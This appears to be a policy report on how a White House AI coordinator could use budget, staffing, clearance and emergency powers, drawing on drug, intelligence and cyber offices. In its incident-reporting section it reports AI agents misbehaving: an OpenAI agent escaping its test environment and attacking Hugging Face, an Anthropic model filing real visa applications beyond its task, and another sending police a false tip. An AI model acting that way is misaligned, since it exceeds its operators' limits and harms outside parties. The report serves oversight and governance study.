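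To certify budgets, a coordinator also needs a strategy to measure them against. GAO found in 2019 that ONDCP had published no strategy in 2017 or 2018, so it could not certify budgets as the law required. ONDCP officials said they had worked from other sources, including Trump's statements as a candidate. The process has since resumed, and agencies were still filing compliance reports for fiscal 2027, according to ONDCP's *National Drug Control Budget 2026 Compliance Review Report* (2026). An AI coordinator would need a strategy that sets out what testing or biosecurity should cost, because without one a refusal to certify would look like a personal opinion.

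### The intelligence director's larger power

When Congress created the post of Director of National Intelligence in 2004, it gave the director more budget power than the drug czar has. The drug czar judges requests that agencies have already written, while the intelligence director issues guidance and then, under the U.S. Code, must "develop and determine" a single budget for the National Intelligence Program, which covers agencies in several departments. As intelligence director, Jay Clayton, who chairs the Super Intelligence Force, therefore has more budget power than any earlier AI coordinator, but it doesn't extend to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center.

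Many of the intelligence agencies belong to cabinet departments, especially the Pentagon, and the departments kept much of their authority. According to Carmack's *Intelligence Community*, a chapter of the conservative Project 2025 plan, the Bush administration first proposed giving the director of national intelligence full budget authority, including over the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, but Congress bargained this away. Robert Gates, Bush's first choice for the job, turned it down, complaining that the director had "no troops and no additional powers really on the budget, hiring, and firing."

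Gates was exaggerating, since deciding what goes into the budget is a real power. But the director's power over the budget is much weaker once Congress has appropriated the money. Carmack reports that directors have trouble moving funds when priorities change, and that agencies go around them to OMB and the appropriations committees, or wait for them to leave. Carmack wanted a stronger director, so he had reason to stress the job's weaknesses, but Richard Clarke had met the same resistance when he tried to influence the CIA's budget. John Ratcliffe, who held the post in Trump's first term, said he made progress only because Trump kept telling the agencies that intelligence matters had to go through him, so even this larger budget power seems to have depended on the president's backing.

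### Did the cyber director's memos move money?

Under the U.S. Code, the National Cyber Director's only power over budgets is to comment on them. Under President Biden, the director's office (ONCD) strengthened this power by issuing a joint guidance memo with OMB every year. In the third memo, *Administration Cybersecurity Priorities for the FY 2026 Budget*, Young and Coker (2024) asked departments to organize their budget requests around the national cyber strategy.

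The memos offered no additional money. In *Administration Cybersecurity Priorities for the FY 2025 Budget* (2023), OMB told departments to meet the priorities within the totals it had already set. A department could comply only by cutting something else or by relabeling work it already planned. The Record's *‘We have to prioritize cybersecurity’ within federal budgets, outgoing cyber czar says* (2025) reports that in January 2025 Harry Coker, the outgoing director, urged the Trump administration to continue the effort. It is not clear that the administration did.

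Cyber spending rose while the memos were in use, but it had been rising faster before. The fiscal 2022 budget requested about $9.8 billion for civilian agencies' cybersecurity, which OMB described as 14 percent more than the year before. The White House prepared that request before ONCD had a director. By fiscal 2025 the figure was about $12.3 billion, an average increase of just under 8 percent a year. The comparison is rough because the first figure is a request and the categories may have changed.

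The trend then reversed. The fiscal 2027 request for civilian cybersecurity was $12.2 billion, down 1.8 percent, according to GovWin's *Civilian Agency Cybersecurity Budgets Vary Widely in the FY 2027 Budget* (2026), even though FedScoop reported that civilian agencies' overall spending on information technology would rise from $67.9 billion to $75.7 billion. CISA would be left with slightly more than $2 billion, according to CyberScoop, compared with roughly $3 billion when Trump returned to office. The law did not require the National Cyber Director to certify these budgets, so he could not withhold certification if he objected.

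The memos were mainly meant to change what departments bought, and totals can't show whether they did. A researcher would have to compare individual requests before and after each memo, but the White House normally keeps those requests confidential. There is little public evidence that the memos shifted funding, and the recent cuts suggest that the memos could not protect it.

A similar memo already exists for AI research. In it, OMB and the White House science office listed AI among their research priorities for fiscal 2027, according to a federal notice, *Office of Science and Technology Policy*. The memo's stated aim is American leadership in AI. A coordinator could ask OMB to add testing and security to the memo next year, which would be quick and require no new law.

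### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that a national strategy calls for five departments to spend $300 million on testing AI models. Four departments request what the strategy says they need. HHS, which is supposed to test whether models can help people make pathogens, needs $60 million but requests only $20 million because its secretary would rather spend the money on hospitals.

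| Department (invented figures, $ millions) | Strategy | Request | Result with comment | Result with certification | Result with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 85 |
| Energy | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 75 |
| Homeland Security | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 35 |
| Treasury | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 25 |
| HHS | 60 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 300 | 260 | 260 | 280 | 280 |

A coordinator who can only comment on budgets can tell the HHS secretary that budgeting $20 million doesn't fit the strategy, but the secretary can leave the budget unchanged.

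With certification, the coordinator notifies HHS in July that an adequate request would be $60 million. HHS submits a request for $60 million, with a statement about how this will affect hospitals, and OMB passes back $40 million. The example assumes that the coordinator wins half of the disputed amount, roughly as McCaffrey did. But OMB may also hold HHS's overall budget fixed, in which case the extra $20 million has to come from another HHS program. If HHS takes it from disease surveillance, the government will learn more about whether a model can help someone design a pathogen, but will take longer to notice if someone releases one.

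A coordinator who controls an appropriation gets the money directly from Congress. The total in the table is still $280 million, but it is divided differently. The coordinator gives HHS its full $60 million and takes $5 million from each of the other four agencies. If HHS still isn't interested, the coordinator can send the biology money to Energy's laboratories instead.

Control makes the money easier to cut, a drawback the table doesn't show. If Congress drops the single $280 million fund, all five testing programs lose their money at once. When the money is in departmental budgets, each secretary has some reason to defend a share of it.

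### Small budgets and private risks

Budget authority may matter less for AI than for drugs or intelligence. GAO put the federal drug control budget at $39 billion for fiscal 2022, and much of drug policy consists of things the government pays for, such as treatment, border inspections and prisons. Federal spending on AI safety is tiny by comparison. Private companies build the most capable models with their own money, and a coordinator who controlled all federal spending on AI testing still couldn't make a company fix a dangerous model.

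This objection is mostly right, and a good reason not to copy the drug office's whole procedure. But some federal spending directly affects AI risk. It pays for the government's own tests, without which officials have to rely on what a company says about its model. It also pays for defending hospitals and federal networks, which helps no matter which company's model an attacker uses. Because the sums are small, an extra $20 million could transform a testing program, and a large department could find the money without much difficulty.

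A broad AI budget would also be hard to define. ONDCP and the agencies have argued for years about which costs count as drug control, and in 2011 ONDCP added 18 agencies or programs to its budget after a review. AI spending would probably be harder to classify, since an Energy Department supercomputer might simulate nuclear weapons one week and test a model the next. A coordinator who had to certify all AI-related spending could spend most of the year arguing about such cases. Certifying only a few specific items, such as model testing and biosecurity evaluations, would be more manageable.

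The coordinator would also benefit from a small fund for urgent tests. ONDCP runs grant programs, and three of the six agencies in GAO's 2011 report found its double role as overseer and program manager difficult. An official at one doubted that ONDCP could be a neutral advocate for the best programs while running some itself. ONDCP replied that its programs were too small to compete with anyone else's. An AI coordinator with a fund would face the same suspicion, but the fund would probably be worth it, because control of an appropriation is the only one of the five budget powers that could pay for an extra test during the 30 days in which the government may have a new model to itself.

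## Staff, expertise and length of service

A fund for urgent tests helps only if someone in the coordinator's office can tell which tests are urgent. Staff also matter because coordinators control little else. DeBacker argues that hiring staff is the only power the National Cyber Director holds independently of the president.

### What the staff do

Much of the work of the coordinator's staff is preparing decisions. Before the deputies meet about a new model, someone has to find out what Commerce and Treasury disagree about, set out the options in terms both accept, and circulate the paper early enough for people to read it. If the coordinator's staff don't write it, one of the departments will. Staff also have to question what agencies tell them, because an agency that reports a model as safe may have barely tested it.

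Tracking deadlines is dull and easy to neglect. In 2025 Trump ordered new rules for research that could make pathogens more dangerous, and gave the White House science office deadlines of 90, 120 and 180 days. According to NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*, the office still had not released them in July 2026. A former official blamed turnover among the people handling the subject. Disagreement over the rules could also explain the delay, and frequent turnover makes it harder for staff to tell which is the cause.

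A coordinator can't be in several meetings at once, so the office needs enough staff to cover them. The Office of the National Cyber Director's 2023 plan for carrying out the national cyber strategy had 69 initiatives across 18 agencies, according to the White House's *Congressional Budget Submission Fiscal Year 2025*. The office averaged 46 staff that year, and some of them presumably handled its own legal, personnel and press work.

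### How many people coordinators have

The most recent figures below come from the White House's *Executive Office of the President* (2026) and the Office of National Drug Control Policy's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* (2026). Budget documents count full-time equivalents, so two people who each work half the year count as one post.

| Office | Posts (fiscal years) | Budget |
|---|---|---|
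| National Cyber Director | 46 in 2023, 65 in 2024, 40 in 2025; 55 requested for 2027 | $17.1 million requested for 2027 |
| Drug policy office | 72 requested for 2027 | $21.8 million requested for 2027, without grants |
| Pandemic office | 27 requested for 2025 | $6.2 million requested for 2025; $250,000 for 2023 and 2024 together |
| Cyber coordinators before 2021 | No separate figure; they belonged to the NSC staff | No separate figure |
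| Whole NSC staff, for comparison | 61 on its own payroll in 2025, plus people on loan | $14.2 million requested for 2027 |

Discussions of ONCD often cite two other numbers, 75 and 85. The U.S. Code lets the director hire up to 75 people outside the normal civil service rules, but it doesn't limit the office's total size. The White House planned 85 posts for 2025 and 2026. Frazier still used that figure in June 2026, but the latest budget has 55.

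Frazier suggested giving the Office of the National Cyber Director more money to recruit experts, since its director has no technical background. But in fiscal 2025 the office committed only about $12 million of its $22 million and let about $9 million expire. It had no confirmed director for more than half of that year, which probably explains some of the underspending. More money wouldn't have helped much until the office had someone to hire people.

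The pandemic office had the opposite problem. At its largest, it had 15 staff according to NOTUS, or more than 20 according to a former leader of the office writing in Think Global Health. Its $250,000 could have paid only one or two of them for a year, so other agencies almost certainly paid the rest.

### Employees, loans and appointees

An office can fill its posts in several ways. The comparison below is partly a matter of judgment, and individuals vary a lot.

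| Type of staff | Loyalty | Memory | Clearances | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent employees | Mainly to the office | Best, if the next president keeps them | Slow for newcomers, but the office benefits for years | Federal scale, from the coordinator's budget |
| Staff on loan | Divided, because they expect to go back | Good on their own agency, but they leave | Security agencies' staff usually have them already | Often from the home agency |
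| Political appointees | To the president | Mostly lost when the president leaves | Slow for people new to government | Federal scale |
| Part-time outside advisers | Divided between government and employer | Little | Hard to justify for a few days' work | They can keep a private income |

Borrowing staff from other agencies is the cheapest way to start. ONCD may borrow people for up to three years without repaying their agencies, and the drug policy office has agreements to borrow staff from the Pentagon and others. But the lending agency loses the person while still paying the salary, so it has some reason to send whoever it can best spare. An official on loan from Commerce may also hesitate to write a paper that would embarrass the Commerce Secretary.

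The pandemic office shows how quickly an office can lose its institutional memory. Time reported that more than half of its 18 staff were leaving by Inauguration Day in January 2025. The new administration inherited six, and by the end of June all six had left. The office's staff had written a playbook for responding to outbreaks, which passed to the NSC. A former official told NOTUS that the new team had probably consulted it, but the official didn't know how closely anyone was following it. In July 2026 the White House put Sara Brenner, a health official on loan from Health and Human Services, in charge of the office, with no staff under her.

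Permanent employees might have prevented some of this, but only if the administration had wanted to keep them. They are most useful in a friendlier transition, when a new coordinator wants to know why the last one dropped an idea and needs someone who remembers.

### The 130-day adviser

Government can also recruit people who want to keep their private jobs by appointing them as special government employees, for temporary duties of no more than 130 days in any 365-day period. They can keep a private salary and have looser ethics rules because the work is supposed to be occasional. The limit averages two and a half days a week. A month of daily crisis meetings, like the one Clarke's group went through in 1999, would use nearly a quarter of the year's allowance.

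David Sacks worked as White House AI and crypto adviser on these terms. He started around January 20, 2025, and remained a general partner at Craft Ventures, the venture capital firm he co-founded. Eight members of Congress calculated in a September letter that he would have used up his 130 days by July 25 if he had worked every business day (Senator Warren's office, 2025). Craft Ventures said he was splitting his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit. The White House said it counted only the days he worked in that role.

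Days of service are hard to count because, under the Office of Government Ethics' guidance, even an unpaid day counts if it includes more than trivial government work. An afternoon of calls from California could therefore count as a day. The lawmakers asked for a list of the days he had worked because no public count existed.

Sacks could serve for 14 months because the cap applies to days worked, not the length of the appointment. On March 26, 2026, he said his time as a special government employee had ended (Bose, Reuters). The White House seems to have been unsure whether he would remain czar. That week a senior adviser told Fox Business that he would (*Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council*), before an official confirmed to Mitchell (2026), in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*, that he would not. Anthropic released Mythos the following month, so the government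 lost its main AI adviser shortly before it most needed one.

Sacks also needed a waiver to work on industries in which he had invested, because a criminal statute bars officials from taking part in matters that affect their own finances. The appointing official can grant one after finding that the financial interest is too small to be likely to affect the person's work. White House counsel David Warrington granted Sacks a waiver for digital assets in March 2025. It covered matters affecting the industry generally, according to wording quoted by The Lever. Loizos's *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service* (2025) reports that a second waiver, in June, covered his AI holdings.

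Weiss (2025), in *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood*, reported that Sacks and his firm had sold more than $200 million in crypto holdings, at least $85 million of which was his own. But they kept more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public, *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). Kathleen Clark, a government ethics scholar, called his waivers "sham ethics waivers". Sacks replied that the job had cost him money and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers.

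Outsiders could not easily judge who was right. The crypto waiver put his stake in Craft's overall portfolio at under 3.8 percent of his assets but gave no dollar amounts. For someone worth $1 billion, 3.8 percent is $38 million, which most people would not consider small. According to a May 2025 letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website, his financial disclosure wasn't public either, so nobody outside government could check the percentages.

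Senator Warren's office proposes a bill that would require the ethics office's approval for such waivers, bar advisers from more matters, and make the disclosures public. Some investors would probably refuse the job on those terms, but that may be an acceptable loss when hiring an AI coordinator. Someone who decides which company's model gets extra scrutiny should work full time and own no shares in any of those companies. The 130-day arrangement makes more sense for a biologist who comes in twice a month to review test results.

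### How much the leader needs to know

Successful coordinators haven't clearly had more technical knowledge than the others. Klain succeeded without a medical background, while Joyce's post was abolished despite his hacking experience.

A leader probably can't delegate the job of judging between experts who disagree. Suppose CAISI reports that a model can't break into a certain network, and the National Security Agency (NSA) reports that it can. Both may have run their tests correctly. If the model succeeds on 1 percent of attempts, a team that tries once will almost certainly see it fail, while a team that makes 100 independent attempts has a 63 percent chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). The coordinator has to know to ask how many times each agency tried, but doesn't need to be able to run either test.

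A good deputy could explain this in ten minutes, but if the deputy is on loan from NSA, CAISI will suspect that the explanation favors NSA, and the coordinator won't be able to tell whether it does. An AI coordinator therefore needs at least a few technical staff from outside the agencies that test models. If the coordinator isn't technical, one of them should be the principal deputy.

Most of the deeper expertise can stay where it is. A weapons laboratory's biologists, for example, would lose access to their equipment if they moved to an office next to the White House. ONCD's statute allows it to use other agencies' staff and facilities if those agencies consent, and an AI coordinator could have the same arrangement. However, the agencies may not have many people to lend. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026), Mahmood points out that CAISI has no statute of its own and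 considers it underfunded. Borrowing CAISI's five best testers might delay the tests that the coordinator wanted to know about.

Departments are also building technical teams. The Treasury Department has budgeted $10 million for 40 AI and cyber engineers, as many people as ONCD had in total in 2025. A coordinator without engineers would have trouble arguing with a department that has 40.

### Talent and information from AI companies

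Many of the people who understand the newest models best work for the companies that build them, and the government can't match their pay. Mahmood puts the 2025 pay ceiling at $195,200 for most federal employees and $250,600 for the most senior, compared with over $500,000 for the median software engineer in the AI industry. Recruits may also have to sell most of their shares. ONCD's 75 flexible posts let the director hire faster, but the statute caps their salaries at the same level that limits ordinary civil service pay.

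Mahmood, who writes for a think tank aligned with Trump, wants Congress to let each agency hire up to 20 AI experts on special pay and to create a reserve of part-time technologists under the 130-day rule. The U.S. Code already provides for staff exchanges between intelligence agencies and private companies, and lists AI among the fields to focus on. As intelligence director, Clayton could presumably use these exchanges to bring in engineers for the Super Intelligence Force.

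An engineer on leave from one developer might see test results for a rival's unreleased model. The usual remedy for such conflicts of interest is to keep people away from matters that involve their employer or its competitors, but only a few companies build the most capable models, so this rule would exclude the engineer from nearly every important case. It is safer to have industry staff design tests than interpret particular results.

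A separate problem is that companies know things about their models that no test will find in 30 days. Advisory bodies don't solve this. The science council that Sacks went on to co-chair includes the chief executives of Nvidia and Meta, who have detailed knowledge but also large interests of their own. A coordinator should ask for their views, but have government testers check what they say.

### Is a bigger office better?

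A larger staff doesn't reliably bring more influence. Ball shaped the AI Action Plan from a junior post, while ONCD had dozens of people and was not driving the response to Mythos. Staff size seems to matter more after a decision, when someone has to call 18 agencies and find out what they've done.

A coordinator can also be too large. It can't reproduce what the agencies do, and partly succeeding would leave two groups doing the same tests. A White House office with several hundred people could start doing CISA's work but wouldn't have enough staff to do it well. Even after the cuts proposed for fiscal 2027, CISA would have 2,528 full-time equivalents, according to AFCEA, a defense and communications association. That is about 46 times ONCD's requested staff.

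The coordinator's office might start running operations secretly. In the 1980s, members of Reagan's National Security Council staff secretly arranged arms sales to Iran and sent some of the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua. Only a few people were involved, so keeping the office small would not necessarily prevent this. A rule barring the coordinator's staff from conducting operations would address the problem more directly than a limit on headcount.

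The Office of National Drug Control Policy has a milder version of the problem. Grants and other programs accounted for about 94 percent of its $464 million in funding in fiscal 2026. The administration now proposes to move most of them to the Departments of Justice and Health and Human Services so that the office can concentrate on leading and coordinating policy. Its staff would remain at 72.

An AI coordinator's office would need about 35 people, by a rough count of the work that could easily be off by ten in either direction. That includes three each for cybersecurity, biology, model testing, infrastructure, foreign AI and loss of control, six for budgets and deadlines, four for companies and Congress, three lawyers, and four in the coordinator's own office. At ONCD's requested cost of about $311,000 per post, the staff would cost about $11 million a year. In an emergency the office would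 need to borrow more people. It should agree on their names and get them cleared in advance, because 30 days is not enough time for either.

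## Powers to settle disputes, assign work and obtain information

Even a well-staffed coordinator has to get secretaries to attend meetings, agencies to meet deadlines and testers to hand over results. The powers that help it do this differ mainly in who can refuse and what happens if they do.

| Power | Who can refuse | What usually happens then |
|---|---|---|
| Calling meetings | A secretary, by sending someone too junior to agree to anything | The meeting settles nothing, or the chair takes the matter to the principals |
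| Setting agendas | Whoever chairs the committee, if the coordinator doesn't | The subject waits |
| Assigning tasks with deadlines | The agency, usually by being late | Nothing, unless OMB or the chief of staff intervenes |
| Clearing documents | The department, by appealing | The document stays unpublished until someone gives way |
| Reviewing rules | The agency head, by appealing to the president | The rule waits |
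| Demanding information | An agency, by citing secrecy; a company, unless a law compels it | The coordinator goes without, or asks the president to order the agency to share |
| Leading in an emergency | Agencies control their own people, and companies their own systems | Each does what it thinks best |

With most of these powers, a coordinator who meets resistance has to find someone more powerful to step in. Clearance is different because the department can't proceed until the reviewer approves. OMB, for example, clears departments' draft bills and congressional testimony, so a department that wants Congress to regulate AI has to convince OMB first.

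### Tasks and deadlines

Presidents usually assign work across departments by order, with a lead agency and a due date for each job. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists nine tasks in Trump's June order on AI and cybersecurity, eight of them due within 30 or 60 days. The order, as published in the Federal Register, names the National Cyber Director five times but doesn't put him in charge of anything. In most of these tasks, other agencies act "in consultation with" him, so they must ask for his view but can ignore it.

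An agency faces no automatic penalty for missing a deadline, and it may have a good reason, such as a lack of funding. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relied on existing appropriations and that Treasury had not specifically requested money for the AI clearinghouse in fiscal 2027. A coordinator should therefore agree with OMB on who will pay for a task before the president signs an order assigning it.

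Deadlines for companies are weaker still. On December 3, 2026, the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force and of several AI companies set deadlines for four goals of a nonbinding accord, including hiring outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Missing a deadline would probably displease the White House but would not break any law.

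### Why OMB can hold up a rule

OMB's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs has the strongest routine clearance power in the Executive Office of the President. President Clinton's 1993 executive order requires agencies to send this office a draft of any significant rule, with an analysis of costs and benefits if the economic effects are large. The office circulates the draft to other departments and White House offices, collects their objections and negotiates changes. The review is supposed to finish within 90 days but can run longer, because an agency that expects a rejection will usually agree to an extension. Unless a law requires otherwise, the agency can't publish the rule while the review is open.

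OMB's review of rules gives it influence because delay hurts the agency but has little effect on OMB. A secretary can ignore a coordinator's advice and carry on as planned, but can't issue a rule without OMB's agreement. OMB therefore seldom has to reject a rule outright, and an office of about 50 people can influence several hundred rules a year.

The power still comes from the president. No statute requires the review, and a company can't get a rule struck down on the grounds that the agency skipped it. But the review has existed for more than four decades, and departments plan for it. In February 2025 Trump extended the review to independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission.

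For AI, the main weakness of OMB's review is that it covers rules but not orders to a single company. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) concludes that Commerce most likely acted against Anthropic under a 2018 export law that lets it privately inform a company that it needs a license. A general rule restricting foreign access to AI models, by contrast, would probably have gone to OMB, where Treasury could have objected.

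A president could close this gap by executive order. The order would require Commerce to send the coordinator any draft directive that restricts a model, and would give the coordinator perhaps 48 hours to collect other departments' objections. If the coordinator missed that deadline, Commerce could go ahead, so a slow coordinator couldn't block urgent action.

### From trade envoy to Trade Representative

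The US Trade Representative has acquired more legal power than any other White House coordinator, but it took a quarter of a century. After Congress took trade talks away from the State Department in 1962, President Kennedy gave the new post to Christian Herter, a former Secretary of State, who had a small staff and worked mainly on one round of tariff negotiations. In 1974 Congress established the office itself by statute and gave its head cabinet rank. President Carter's reorganization, which took effect in 1980, gave the representative "primary responsibility" for trade policy and moved more negotiations out of the State Department. In 1988 Congress let the representative decide whether a foreign country's trade practices were unfair and retaliate with tariffs, subject to the president's direction.

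Frazier's June 2026 proposal to borrow this wording for the National Cyber Director would give the director primary responsibility for cyber strategy "within the Executive Office of the President". This would help the director in a dispute with the NSC staff or the science adviser over who leads, which is useful because several White House offices share the subject. It wouldn't help much against the Commerce Secretary or the NSA Director, who work outside the Executive Office and have their own legal powers.

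Frazier also suggests making the director the lead on emerging cyber risks, which could backfire. He cites a Politico report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pushed for the AI order partly because he worried that the director, Sean Cairncross, was moving too slowly. If the law had made Cairncross the lead, he could have told Bessent to wait. A statute that names a lead should let another department act if the lead does nothing for a set period.

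Frazier briefly proposes that Congress authorize the director's office to make sure that agencies' regulations don't conflict with each other or with national cyber policy. This may be the most useful part of the proposal, but on its own it would be another duty without the power to enforce it. When ONCD tried to align cyber rules earlier, it had no way to hold up a rule that didn't fit. Congress could address this by barring OMB from clearing a cyber rule in its review until the director had commented. An AI coordinator could have the same arrangement for rules about AI models.

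### Who leads in an emergency

In July 2016 President Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41), which divided the response to cyberattacks among three lead agencies. The Justice Department, through the FBI, pursues the attackers. Homeland Security helps the victims protect and repair their systems. The Director of National Intelligence's office pulls together what the intelligence agencies know.

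For a significant incident, these agencies form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group. The group plans the work and shares information, but each agency keeps control of its own people unless the agency heads agree otherwise. Policy disputes go to a separate White House group, which the NSC's cybersecurity coordinator was supposed to chair. PPD-41 also has a provision that would be worth copying for AI. It lets any two of the participating agencies ask for a coordination group, so one reluctant White House official can't prevent it.

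The system faced a hard test in December 2020, when the security company FireEye discovered that hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds software. US officials later attributed the attack to Russian intelligence. The agencies formed a coordination group within days, but two years earlier John Bolton had abolished the post of coordinator, whose holder PPD-41 put in charge of policy. In February 2021 the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee complained that the response was disorganized and needed a leader. The White House answered that Anne Neuberger, Biden's deputy national security adviser for cyber, was already leading it.

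CISA moved faster than the group did. On the day the SolarWinds attack became public, it used its statutory power over civilian agencies' networks to order the agencies to disconnect the affected software. It didn't have to get agreement at a meeting first. The order didn't apply to private companies, which made up most of SolarWinds' customers.

The limits on the government's power over private systems came up again in early 2021, when hackers broke into thousands of Microsoft Exchange email servers. Companies joined the coordination group this time, but the FBI still needed a court's permission to delete the attackers' code from private servers whose owners had not removed it. GAO later found that both groups had given agencies a useful place to coordinate, but that sharing information was often slow and difficult.

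In May 2021 a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a pipeline that supplied much of the East Coast's fuel. The company contacted the FBI but not CISA, whose acting director told the Senate he doubted it would have called CISA if the FBI had not brought CISA in. PPD-41 gave the Energy Department only a supporting role in the federal response, but the White House could change that division of labor quickly, and it put the department in charge. This was probably sensible, because fuel shortages were the biggest problem by then.

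PPD-41 would fit some AI emergencies badly. Its three roles still make sense if criminals use a model to attack a hospital. But if a developer loses control of its own model, there may be no attacker for the FBI to pursue, and the developer has the logs, the engineers and the off switch. An AI version would need a fourth lead agency to work with the developer. CAISI, which has the contacts, and NSA, which has the secure facilities, could each reasonably expect the job, so a coordinator should choose between them before an emergency.

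### Orders that agencies must obey

Trump signed the *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems* (NSPM-12) on June 12, 2026, according to MeriTalk. The memorandum covers computer systems that handle classified information or support military and intelligence work, and it lets officials give orders to other departments. When these systems face a substantial threat, the NSA Director can send an agency head an emergency directive to take any lawful action needed to protect one, including a system that a contractor runs for the agency.

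NSPM-12 re-establishes the Committee on National Security Systems and requires agencies to comply with its directives. The committee's four members represent the Pentagon, the Director of National Intelligence, OMB and NSA. The NSA Director could issue standing directives under a 2022 memorandum from President Biden, but NSPM-12 rescinds that memorandum and has the committee decide which of those directives to adopt. MeriTalk describes the Director's role as strengthened, which is right for emergencies but misleading for standing directives. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) also attributes the binding directives to the committee.

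The committee's design could be a model for AI. A member of the NSC staff chairs it, but it issues directives "through its members", presumably because an unconfirmed staffer can't hold delegated presidential powers. An AI coordinator could likewise chair a committee of officials who have legal authority, and get binding orders from it without having that authority. The National Cyber Director has a much weaker position on the committee, since he may only recommend a representative to advise its members.

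This power covers only the government's own systems. If tests showed that a model was leaking secrets, the NSA Director could order the Pentagon to disconnect it from a classified network immediately, but the developer could still sell the model and a bank could still use it.

### Reports of incidents at AI labs

Getting incident reports takes time even inside the government, where the president can order agencies to cooperate. NSPM-12 allowed about six months: 60 days for the NSA Director to recommend which incidents agencies must report, another 60 for the committee to adopt the recommendations, and 60 more for agencies to update their own policies.

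AI developers have more freedom. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI and other companies then disclosed several similar breakouts, often weeks or months after they happened and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026).

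GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, notes that California officials thought the Hugging Face attack fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European Union, but EU law doesn't require an independent investigation.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as an incident. An Anthropic model under test was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) compares this case with voluntary guidance that CISA, NSA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology published in October. The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent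 takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. The definition covers cases in which nobody outside the company is harmed, but it generally excludes those in which an attacker tricked the agent into misbehaving.

This definition is useful because most cyber reporting laws cover attacks on a company's systems, and nobody had attacked Anthropic. One such law, which Congress passed in 2022, requires critical infrastructure companies to report serious attacks to CISA within 72 hours and lets CISA subpoena those that don't. These provisions take effect only after CISA completes a rule, and it missed its October 2025 deadline.

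A 72-hour deadline might also achieve less than people expect. In July an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer reports that Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. Most of the delay came before the company knew there was anything to report. A reporting law would therefore also need to require developers to monitor their models' actions and keep the logs.

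Companies also have reasons to keep quiet. Hoefer points out that a candid report would help a plaintiff or prosecutor show what the company knew and when. The White House has given companies more reason to keep quiet by preferring lawsuits to new rules as a way to keep AI safe (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). GovAI suggests a trial of safe harbors, which would protect companies that report early and honestly. A 2015 law already gives companies some legal protection when they share information about cyber threats, but as of mid-November it was due to expire in December 2026.

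Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the Force is building a reporting system for labs but has no statutory authority. Even a voluntary system may need OMB's approval, which the Paperwork Reduction Act generally requires before an agency puts the same questions to ten or more companies. A request to most of an industry normally counts as going to ten or more, even if the industry has fewer companies than that. If the agency doesn't get approval, it can't penalize a company for not answering.

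### Access to test results

A coordinator might not be able to see the results of every test a federal agency runs, because the agency may have promised the developer confidentiality. The June order subjects developers' sharing of models to trade-secret protections and disclosure rules. Commerce could therefore tell the coordinator, perhaps correctly, that its agreement with a developer doesn't allow it to pass on the results. The simplest solution is to name the coordinator's office as an authorized recipient in every new testing agreement. Adding it to older agreements would require the developer's consent.

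The opposite danger is that the White House gets too close to the testers. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that officials at CAISI, which had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The headline of the story, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), mentions concerns about the center's independence. These concerns are reasonable even if nobody has interfered, because a tester who briefs the White House before finishing a test will learn which answer would be welcome. A coordinator should receive the full results in writing at the same time as the center's superiors in Commerce, and should have no power to change them.

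### When people disagree about the danger

The dispute over Anthropic's models in June 2026 was mainly between the government and the company. Officials first asked Anthropic to pause the release and turned to export controls when that failed, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, citing Politico, describes tense calls between the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and officials including Cairncross, Bessent and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. One official called export controls "a last resort" after hours of begging. The National Cyber Director could take part in these appeals, but Commerce had the power to require a license and threaten penalties.

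Officials believed that findings from Amazon proved there was a security risk. Anthropic considered the flaws minor and common to other models, and argued that the same standard would stop every developer from releasing anything new. Outsiders couldn't judge who was right, because the government published neither its order nor its reasons. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic disabled the models for everyone to make sure it complied.

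A coordinator could have improved this process without any new legal power. Each agency and the company would write down what they tested, how many times they tried and what happened. A laboratory that had not taken part would repeat the disputed test within a few days. If the agencies and the company still disagreed, the president would get one paper with every position in it. This would take perhaps a week, which might be too long if attackers already had the model. Commerce would therefore need to be able to restrict access in the meantime.

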